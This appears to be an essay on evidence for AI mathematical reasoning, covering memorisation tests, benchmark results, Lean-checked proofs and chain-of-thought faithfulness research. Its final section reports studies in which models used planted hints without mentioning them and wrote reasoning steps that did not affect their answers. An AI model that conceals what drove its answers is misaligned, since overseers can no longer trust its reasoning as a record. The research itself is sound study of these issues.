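Competitions provide a milder version of the test, since each year's exam has new questions in a familiar style. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) noted that models scored lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, although people had scored higher on the 2025 exam. It suggested that questions from the older exam might have leaked into the training data. AIME is now too easy to reveal much about memorisation, since even VibeThinker-3B answers nearly every question correctly.

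First Proof's second batch contains a much harder altered problem. A flat strip of paper can be twisted into a Möbius band only if its length is more than √3 times its width. Richard Schwartz proved this in a paper published in 2025, after the question had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a strip of triangles that may change shape. In each triangle, the edge on the border of the strip must get shorter, and the other two must get longer. The limit is still √3, but his theorem no longer applies, because it is about paper that bends without stretching.

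ProofCouncil, the Moonshot Harness and GPT-5.5 Pro all passed by translating Schwartz's proof into the new setting. They followed it so closely that solutions reused his labels for points and lines, but none properly credited him. The referees rejected the solution from Momus, which made the error that altered problems are designed to catch: it applied the original theorem as though the change made no difference.

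The best public systems of mid-2026 could adapt a difficult proof to a case that its theorem doesn't cover. Schwartz estimates that a good graduate student who knew the original proof could do the same fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. The result is therefore strong evidence that the systems can recombine known ideas skilfully, but weak evidence that they could have found the original idea. The test also covered only one problem, with one attempt per system.

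### The dispute over puzzles

A program can generate new versions of a puzzle at any size and check every move. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple chose four puzzles for this reason. In June 2025 they reported that reasoning models solved the smaller versions but failed almost completely beyond a certain size.

The most discussed puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with n disks of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15.

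Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, running each version of a puzzle 25 times. The models without reasoning did as well or better on the easiest versions, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and accuracy fell to zero for both on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

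The main reply came within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Claude Opus, makes three objections. The strongest concerns river crossing, another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without anyone being left in the wrong company. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted them as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms the error. With a boat for k people, where k is less than 4, at most 2k − 1 pairs can cross, which is five when k is 3.

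Lawsen also argues that the models ran into their token limits. This objection is weaker. By his own corrected figure of about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, but most of the models' accuracy had already collapsed before 9. His fallback argument is that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. He cites a replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

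Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. They succeeded with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though he could afford only a few trials. This shows that a model can produce the right algorithm and still fail to carry it out move by move. But the result is poor evidence against memorisation, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recite.

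Occasional slips could account for much of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time and never notices its mistakes. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and so roughly squares the chance of success:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

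A model like this would seem to lose the ability as four or five disks were added, although its reliability per move had not changed. Slips alone don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) is a later retest that used only the Tower of Hanoi, to avoid the faulty river crossings, and allowed 30,000 tokens per answer. No answer reached that limit, and the paper concludes that a shortage of tokens was not the main cause of failure.

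Models have since become able to carry out longer tasks. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 managed about as many steps in one turn as a tower of 7 disks requires, and GPT-5 about as many as 11 disks require. The comparison is rough, because keeping a running total is simpler than tracking three pegs, but it suggests that the collapse of 2025 was a limit of those particular models.

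The dispute weakens the original claim's contrast between large and small models. DeepSeek-R1, a large model, failed at a puzzle that a program of a few lines can solve, while small special-purpose networks can do well on the puzzles they are built for. If a million-parameter model fails "basic puzzles", we learn little about the effect of its size until we know how long the puzzles were and whether the model could write a program.

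### Fourteen models and one counterexample

Alpöge's map allows a different test, in which the information the model has memorised is wrong. A model trained before 19 July 2026 will have read many times that the Jacobian conjecture is open. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* reports that its author asked Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, whether mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude objected that "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found". The question gave it nothing to calculate, so it could only repeat what it had learned.

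A blogger tried the harder case by showing the map itself to 14 models from different developers, without web search. The blogger wrote in the prompt that they might have found a counterexample, and gave the formula, the determinant and the three points with the same image. Seven models confirmed the counterexample despite what they had learned about the conjecture: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Max, Muse Spark 1.1 and Seed 2.0 Lite.

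Five models rejected the counterexample: GLM 5.2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Mercury 2, North Mini Code and Laguna XS 2.1. They worked through the problem but argued that the determinant was not constant. It is −2 everywhere, so each must have made a mistake. Of the other two, MiniMax M3 ran out of space, and Claude Opus 4.8 assumed the counterexample was already known and asked for more information.

The models may have rejected the claim because they expected it to be false and accepted a faulty calculation that agreed with them. Or they may not be good enough at expanding long polynomials without software. The blogger's second prompt provides some evidence about these explanations. It gave the same map without mentioning the conjecture, and said that a cat had typed the formula by walking on the keyboard. This time Mercury 2 called the formula and its stated properties "perfectly consistent", and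 GLM 5.2 questioned them at first but then accepted them. MiniMax M3 described the map's main properties correctly without noticing that they refute a famous conjecture. Nemotron 3 Ultra still said that the determinant was wrong.

This fits the idea that the conjecture's name made some models less likely to rely on the algebra. But the blogger reports only one answer per model to each prompt, and answers can easily change from one run to the next. Running each prompt twenty times on each model would show whether removing the name makes a difference.

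The trial also doesn't show whether the seven models that agreed had checked the determinant or just trusted the user. An altered map would help. Adding 3xy + 2x²y² to the first component, P, leaves the three points with the same image, because xy is 0 at one of them and −3/2 at the other two, and the added terms sum to zero in both cases. But the determinant is no longer constant, since it is −2 at the origin and 16 at (1, 0, 0). A model that calculates the determinant should accept Alpöge's map and reject this one, while a model that goes along with the user will accept both.

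### Rediscovery and the training cutoff

Researchers can also give a model a problem that people have recently solved and see whether it rediscovers the solution. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) keeps a collection of problems for this purpose, and moved four into it after they were resolved in 2026. It also removed a problem from an earlier version of its benchmark after finding that the answer was already in the literature.

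A rediscovery counts as evidence only if the model's training cutoff comes before the solution first appeared in public in any form, including a preprint or a forum post. Otherwise the solution may be in the model's parameters, as Alon's proof probably was in GPT-5's and as the unit distance construction may have been when Colosseum rediscovered it. The cutoff date should come from the developer, because a model's answer about its own cutoff can be wrong. In the trial with the cat, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer was early 2023, which is hard to believe of a leading model in July 2026.

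For the unit distance problem, the training data must end before 20 May 2026, and for the Jacobian conjecture before 19 July.

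## Results over whole lists of open problems

When a company announces a solved conjecture, it seldom publishes how many problems it tried or how many runs it paid for, so readers can't calculate a success rate. They hear about the attempts that worked, which are a poor sample of all the attempts. As Tao put it in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Wood similarly objected that the unit distance announcement left out the wrong proofs. Litt's comment that the model "got lucky" with its problem is related, because a company that works through a long list will eventually reach a problem that known methods can settle.

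Wrong proofs can be as common as right ones. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a benchmark of open problems on which GPT-6 Astra, with two hours for each, produced nothing that passed both a checking program and a language-model judge. OpenAI then tried its internal models and submitted proposed solutions to 21 of the problems. The benchmark's creators accepted ten as genuine solutions to the problems they had set. An announcement of only those ten would not show how many other proposals had failed.

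### FrontierMath Erdős

To avoid the selection effect, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list before any model tried it. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 problems still open on his website. He had earlier criticised using the whole website as a benchmark, because many of its problems are obscure and some need only a small change to a known technique. For this list he picked the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

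A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Fifty of the formal statements come from an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked that each one matched the original problem. A program called Comparator accepts a proof only if the proof establishes exactly the given statement, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes a fresh check by Lean's kernel, the small core program that tests every inference.

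Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could use algebra software and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) settled none.

Claude Fable 5, the model that Alpöge credited for the Jacobian counterexample, therefore scored zero on this list. The two results are compatible, because a model with a 4 per cent chance on every conjecture would score zero about 6 per cent of the time. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, since some arguments rely on standard theorems that Lean's library lacks and the model would have to prove those as well.

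Astra's budget was accidentally larger than the others'. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by leaving out a third success, which had cost $405.

They also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or different settings, and report these separately from the benchmark score. Across all its attempts, Astra settled five of the conjectures at least once:

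| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had between two and five completed attempts. All 172 of those attempts failed.

Sampling luck would have spread the successes more evenly across the problems. In these figures, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7 per cent. If every problem had that success rate, the chance of six successes in six attempts at a given problem would be about one in seven million. Astra solves two of the problems very reliably and three sometimes, and its success rate on most of the rest is low, perhaps zero.

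The repeated attempts also make the comparison between models more convincing than two successes against none would be. Astra settled problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, always for less than $300, while each of the other four models failed at both. A model with a success rate close to Astra's would be unlikely to fail at both. It is unclear whether size explains the difference, because the developers have not disclosed the models' parameter counts, and Astra is also newer and differently trained.

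Recitation is also implausible, because nobody knew a proof of any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026. The variety of the answers is further evidence against it, since a model that had stored a proof would probably have produced the same one each time. In problem 126, one takes n whole numbers, adds every pair of them, and counts the primes that divide at least one of the sums. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that there are always at least about log n such primes, and Erdős later asked for a better bound. Astra found three different arguments, which gave bounds of n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, the best of these raises the guaranteed number of primes from about 14 to 1,000.

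Problem 1 is the oldest of the five and dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough. Bloom has restated the argument in terms of lattices, which he finds more natural. He considers the proof for problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects people to need some time to understand it properly.

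The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 for Astra's two successes, or $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems settled. That is cheap for an important theorem, but most of the money went to problems Astra never solved, and spending more on those might not have helped.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI list, has a higher success rate. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), people and AI systems had solved ten of its 49 problems by autumn 2026, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. The proposers and referees had graded the problems by importance in advance. Solvers succeeded on six of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, two of the 18 "solid results", one of the six "major advances" and one of the three "breakthroughs". The top two grades contain too few problems to show whether more important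 problems are harder for AI. The list counts problems rather than attempts, so it gives no success rate per run. Most of its problems require finding an object that a program can check, and Epoch estimates that 10 to 40 per cent have no solution of the required kind.

### The announcements from July to December

The best-known results of late 2026 do not come from a list of problems that outsiders fixed beforehand. They vary widely in how much people contributed and how much the developers disclosed.

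In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. A cycle double cover is a collection of closed loops in a graph that together use every line exactly twice. For example, the outlines of a tetrahedron's four triangular faces use each of its six edges twice. The conjecture was that every graph has such a cover unless removing a single line would cut the graph apart. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) describes the prompt, which OpenAI published. In it, OpenAI told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel, work for at least eight hours, and not dismiss the problem because it was unsolved. Andrew Sutherland of MIT says that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the effort. The prompt does not show how many other prompts OpenAI had tried.

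The proof is short and combines existing methods. Sutherland suspects that a reputation for difficulty keeps experts away from some problems that are not very hard. If so, a company that tries every famous problem will solve these first, and their fame will make them seem harder than they were.

On 1 August, OpenAI released ten results, including both proofs and counterexamples. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection" but does not give the number of problems they were selected from. An internal version of Astra produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. The tokens would have cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. OpenAI's wording suggests this figure is the total for all ten results, but Willison (2026) takes it as the cost of each. He also points out that OpenAI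 did not disclose how many problems it spent money on without solving them.

The September result was a proof by an internal OpenAI model about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It shows that a flow that starts smoothly can break down in finite time. The Next Web reports that the model used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours. Such a flow is a counterexample to the idea that these flows always stay smooth, though verifying it takes a long proof.

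How much people helped is in dispute. Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had spent about a year using Anthropic's models to develop an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI sent its prompt after hearing about their work, which OpenAI denies. If the prompt did draw on that work, it gave the model the right approach to start from, which is one of the most valuable hints a person can give.

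The first large release that allowed a rough estimate of the success rate came in October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. If each group settles one problem, the rate is about 9 per cent. The true rate could be lower, because some papers have no Lean proof and, OpenAI warns, may contain errors. OpenAI chose the problems, so their average difficulty is unknown. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

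The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Of all these results, it had the most acknowledged human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an account of months of repeated work in which Alpöge guided the model. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) adds that Alpöge began the search in a simpler setting, then moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof shows what an expert and a model can do together, but we can't tell from it what the model would have done alone.

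On 4 December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any smooth space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. An internal model constructed spaces for which no smooth match exists. There seems to be no public account of how many runs or agents it used, or of what people contributed. The published proofs follow two routes. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) explains that one uses "lasagna modules", a tool Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, so the model again built on human methods, at least on that route.

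### Why luck is a poor explanation for long proofs

A short witness, such as Alpöge's three polynomials, is much more likely to be a lucky guess than a long proof is. Disproving a conjecture can also require a general proof. To disprove problem 74, for example, Astra had to show that no graph of a certain kind exists, which is a statement about infinitely many graphs.

However, a proof checker weakens the argument from length. Suppose a proof consists of 100 lemmas (intermediate results), and a model has a 10 per cent chance of proving each one in a single try. Without feedback, it would get all 100 right about once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. If Lean checks each lemma as the model writes it, the model needs about ten tries per lemma, or 1,000 in total. The Riemann proof's 17 million correct lines of Lean are therefore not evidence that Claude rarely makes mistakes. The plan is harder to get right by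 luck, because every lemma must be true and together they must imply the theorem. Lean can reject a bad proof of a lemma, but it gives little warning that a plan will fail.

The number of results is better evidence than the length of any one of them. If OpenAI's internal model had a one in a thousand chance of settling each of the 4,000 problems per run, it would have needed about 98 runs per problem, or roughly 390,000 in total, to settle 9 per cent of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation for most results. At that rate, the runs would have taken more than a million hours. The model more likely had a higher success rate and needed far fewer runs, though "a single prompt" could still mean the same prompt sent many times.

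Undisclosed attempts therefore cast little doubt on whether the strongest models can do research mathematics. But without a record of those attempts, readers can't tell how reliably a model can repeat a success, which kinds of problem it never solves, or how many wrong proofs someone had to reject. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) propose in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that developers report how they selected their problems, how many they attempted and abandoned, and what they spent in total, including on failures. With those figures, outsiders could calculate success rates for the announced results, as they can for FrontierMath Erdős.

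Gowers saw a different pattern in the results up to September. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he accepted that models can prove general statements but thought their strongest proofs did not match their strongest disproofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later removed that gap for a model working with an expert. It is less clear whether the gap remains for models working alone, though two of Astra's successes on FrontierMath Erdős (problems 548 and 571) were full proofs of conjectures that specialists had proved only in special cases.

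### What a proof checker confirms

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to check that the statement matches what mathematicians meant, and even a correct translation may require a choice between meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. One part of problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

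Small differences in wording can matter even in very careful work. Thomas Hales led a project to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which gives the greatest possible density of a packing of equal spheres. Kallel and El Louadi recall a later criticism of one of his bounds. The bound on the density inside a ball of radius r was π/√18 + c/r, where c could depend on the packing. The intended statement needed a single c for all packings. A proof checker would accept a valid proof of either version.

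*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a formal proof that takes some published theorems as given. To look for faulty definitions, its developers had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they thought possible, or to contradict one of the published theorems. Success would have suggested that a definition or an assumption was wrong. Their checks found one formal statement that did not match its source and another that accurately reproduced an error in its source.

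The Riemann proof was much easier to check in this respect. Eight days before its release, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any such proof: whether its formal statement means the same as the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it does so without exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to examine a new one. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that they used several proof checkers, so a bug in one would not have been enough to let a false proof through. They did not need to understand the argument, which would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary writing.

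Lean checked only part of the Poincaré result. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the formal proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers claim more, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, notes that the Lean proof takes a different route from the main paper, so it does not confirm that paper's argument.

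### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

The fourth of OpenAI's August results shows how a dispute can continue after Lean has accepted a proof. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from each group, and different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that different infinite groups never do so if they have two properties. The first, property (T), makes a group rigid in a technical sense. The second, ICC, means that every element h except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements ghg⁻¹ for g in the group. OpenAI's model constructed infinitely many different groups that have both properties and share the same algebra, according to MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*.

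Within a day, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups do not satisfy the ICC condition. In Kallel and El Louadi's account, a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. Others noticed that the critique looked machine-generated and that its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some participants asked language models which side was right. Four weeks after the announcement, Kallel and El Louadi still considered the matter unresolved.

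They take no side on the mathematics, but they establish that the formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. They think the open question is whether the lemmas used to prove the condition apply to the groups that OpenAI's model constructed. An accepted Lean proof cannot have a gap there, because Lean rejects a lemma applied where its assumptions fail. The critique could still be right about the written manuscript, or a definition elsewhere in the formal statement could be wrong.

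The definitions need an expert reader. The formal statement is only 223 lines long, but it contains 22 definitions of its own, including those of property (T) and the von Neumann algebra. OpenAI's records list the whole release as "agent-reviewed", so there is no record that a human specialist checked the definitions.

Kallel and El Louadi point to one detail that such a reader would have to settle. Property (T) is a condition on all the ways a group can act on Hilbert spaces. OpenAI's definition covers only Hilbert spaces in the same "universe" as the group, and Lean uses universes to limit the size of collections. The restriction should be harmless here because the groups are countable, so any vector, together with everything the group can move it to, lies in a subspace small enough for the definition to cover. A specialist who noticed the restriction could settle the point in a few lines.

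Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, has since constructed a counterexample to Connes's conjecture independently of OpenAI's project. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, note that Zhou had help from GPT-5.6 Sol and found a pair of groups, not an infinite family. The conjecture is therefore false even if OpenAI's proof has a flaw, but Zhou's result does not confirm the stronger claim of an infinite family.

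Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed 18 assessments of the ten August results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem. Only one assessment covers the Connes result, and one reviewer wanted major revisions to the written proof of the result on the volumes of convex bodies. Sienicki and Sienicki also withdrew one of their own objections, which was reasonable for the formula they had read but did not apply to the one in OpenAI's manuscript. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

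## Evidence from inside the model: written reasoning and internal computation

A proof checker can establish that an argument is valid, but not how the model found it. The chain of thought is the obvious place to look for that, because it can contain what a finished proof leaves out, such as dead ends, changes of approach and checks of intermediate results. In the published transcript for the unit distance problem, the model tries many ideas that fail before it reaches number fields, which one would not expect if it had memorised the answer.

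Many researchers go further and treat such text as an explanation of how a model works. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought did so. But a chain of thought need not describe the computation that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

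The computation that Lindsey and colleagues traced inside the model differed from its explanation. One part estimated that the sum was near 92. Another part worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together these gave 95. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. The model wrote its explanation after answering, but text written before an answer can be misleading too.

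### Hints that models use without mentioning

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. They usually test this by planting a hint. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added remark, such as "a professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

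In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and extends the test to 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Their rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its parameter count did. Three automated methods of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the method used.

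A final answer reveals much less than the full chain of thought. Young used a keyword search and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking text but only 28.6 per cent of their answers. OpenAI's rewritten summary for the unit distance problem could likewise omit influences that the original pages would show.

Young also describes an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. So a model may have relied on a good idea in a mathematician's prompt even if its chain of thought never mentions it.

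Training gives models little incentive to write faithful reasoning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards checks the final answer, so a chain of thought that conceals where the answer came from can earn as much reward as one that reveals it. NYU reports that Pavel Izmailov, who teaches there and works with Anthropic's reasoning team, told Quanta Magazine that the chances that current training encourages faithful chains are "not very high" (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026).

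Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting something is different from giving a false account. A chain of thought compresses a large parallel computation into a line of text, so it has to omit a great deal. Many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. This is a good reason not to read a rate of 25 per cent as meaning that three quarters of the reasoning is invented. But an unmentioned hint still matters when the question is whether a model had help.

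### When a model needs its written steps

A model can use a clue such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, because the clue takes no working out. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore tested clues that are harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It chose mathematics questions with whole-number answers that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, and added a clue to each. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue.

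One clue was an invented email exchange containing a brainteaser. A donkey eats 3 inches from the end of a piece of pasta and leaves 8 inches. The email explains that adding 4 to the pasta's original length gives the answer to the question, so the model has to work out that 3 + 8 = 11 and 11 + 4 = 15.

METR also measured which clues a model could decode without writing anything, then examined 21,272 runs with clues that required written steps. The written reasoning plausibly omitted both the decoding steps and any mention of the clue in only three of these runs. The models did not reliably meet a stricter standard, which requires them to acknowledge the clue, even when the clues were difficult. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently, which may have made them more open about doing so.

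METR's second experiment is more relevant to finding out where a mathematical result came from. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the questions and the chains of thought, but not the prompts, and asked whether the model in each case had solved the problem or used a clue. METR reports that o3 correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the cases where a model had used a clue and 96.2 per cent of the genuine solutions. Reading an unedited chain in a similar way might show whether a model derived a disproof or took its main idea from the prompt. METR did not test whether o3 could recognise an answer that a model had memorised.

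Given these results, chains of thought are more informative for research mathematics than the hint studies suggest. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has to work through a long argument in the written text. Grading a transcript can therefore reveal a good deal about how the model tackled a hard problem, if the transcript is complete. The transcript is still weak evidence of what caused the answer, because a reader can't tell which of the written steps the model used.

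### Cutting and corrupting the steps

One way to test whether a model uses its written steps is to change one and check the answer. Suppose a model calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by writing 21, then 42, then 49. An experimenter changes the 21 to 22, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model answers 51, it used the altered step. If it answers 49, it either repeated the addition or already had the answer. Any other number shows only that the change disrupted it.

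*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses interventions with a known target answer, like the 51 here. This is a stricter test than measuring how far accuracy falls, because almost any damage to a chain of reasoning might lower accuracy.

The effect of changing a step also depends on whether the later steps stay in place. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing only one step rarely had a meaningful effect. Chains of thought contain repetition, so a model can recover the answer from another step. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents this by corrupting a step and removing everything after it. Repeating the test at different positions shows where in the chain a change has the most influence.

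Many steps in a model's written reasoning seem to have very little effect on its answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) stops a model partway through its reasoning, prompts it for a final answer, and compares its answers with and without small changes to the numbers in a step. It calls a step "decorative" if the change makes almost no difference. Quanta Magazine describes research from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had minimal effect on answers to benchmark mathematics questions. Removing half of them barely reduced the models' performance.

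In another test, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced suspect steps with steps of the same length from other problems. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The suspect steps were therefore less useful than the others, but no single step mattered much.

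A step that doesn't affect the answer may still have been part of a real search. For example, deleting the text about one of Claude's 650 failed ideas in number theory might leave the final proof unchanged, even if trying that idea helped rule out an approach. Benchmark questions may also be easy enough for a model to answer without most of its written work.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* describes a 2023 experiment on one family of models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. The model with 13 billion depended on its chain of thought more than the smaller and larger models did. A plausible explanation is that the smallest models could not make good use of written steps, while the largest could often answer without them. A model could therefore fail this test because the questions were too easy for it. The working definition of reasoning requires steps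 that bear on the answer, so a fair test needs problems that the model can't solve without those steps.

*Thought Branches* (2025) restarts a model from different points in its own chain of thought and compares the resulting answers. This is a gentler intervention than inserting text the model would not have written. The comparison can show whether a hint changed how the model framed the problem at the start, affected its judgement near the end, or introduced a small bias throughout.

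The same method could test the turning point in the unit distance run. OpenAI could restart its model a hundred times from just before it turned to number fields, and a hundred times from just after. If the success rate jumped from, say, 5 to 80 per cent, most of the difficulty would have been in thinking of using number fields. If the rate hardly changed, either the model would probably have found the idea anyway or the hard part would have come later. Outsiders can't run this test because they have neither the model nor the original chain of thought.

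Intervening on the written reasoning gives better evidence than just reading it, because it tests what the text causes. It does not show what the model computes between one token and the next.

### A small network that learned to add on a circle

Researchers have worked out the internal computation of some very small networks almost completely. The best-known example does modular addition, in which counting starts again from 0 after the largest number, as on a clock. With the seven numbers 0 to 6, the sum of 3 and 5 is 1, because 8 is one more than 7.

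Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 in this way. The dimensions they give imply about 230,000 parameters, less than a quarter of the million in the original claim. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others, so it had memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

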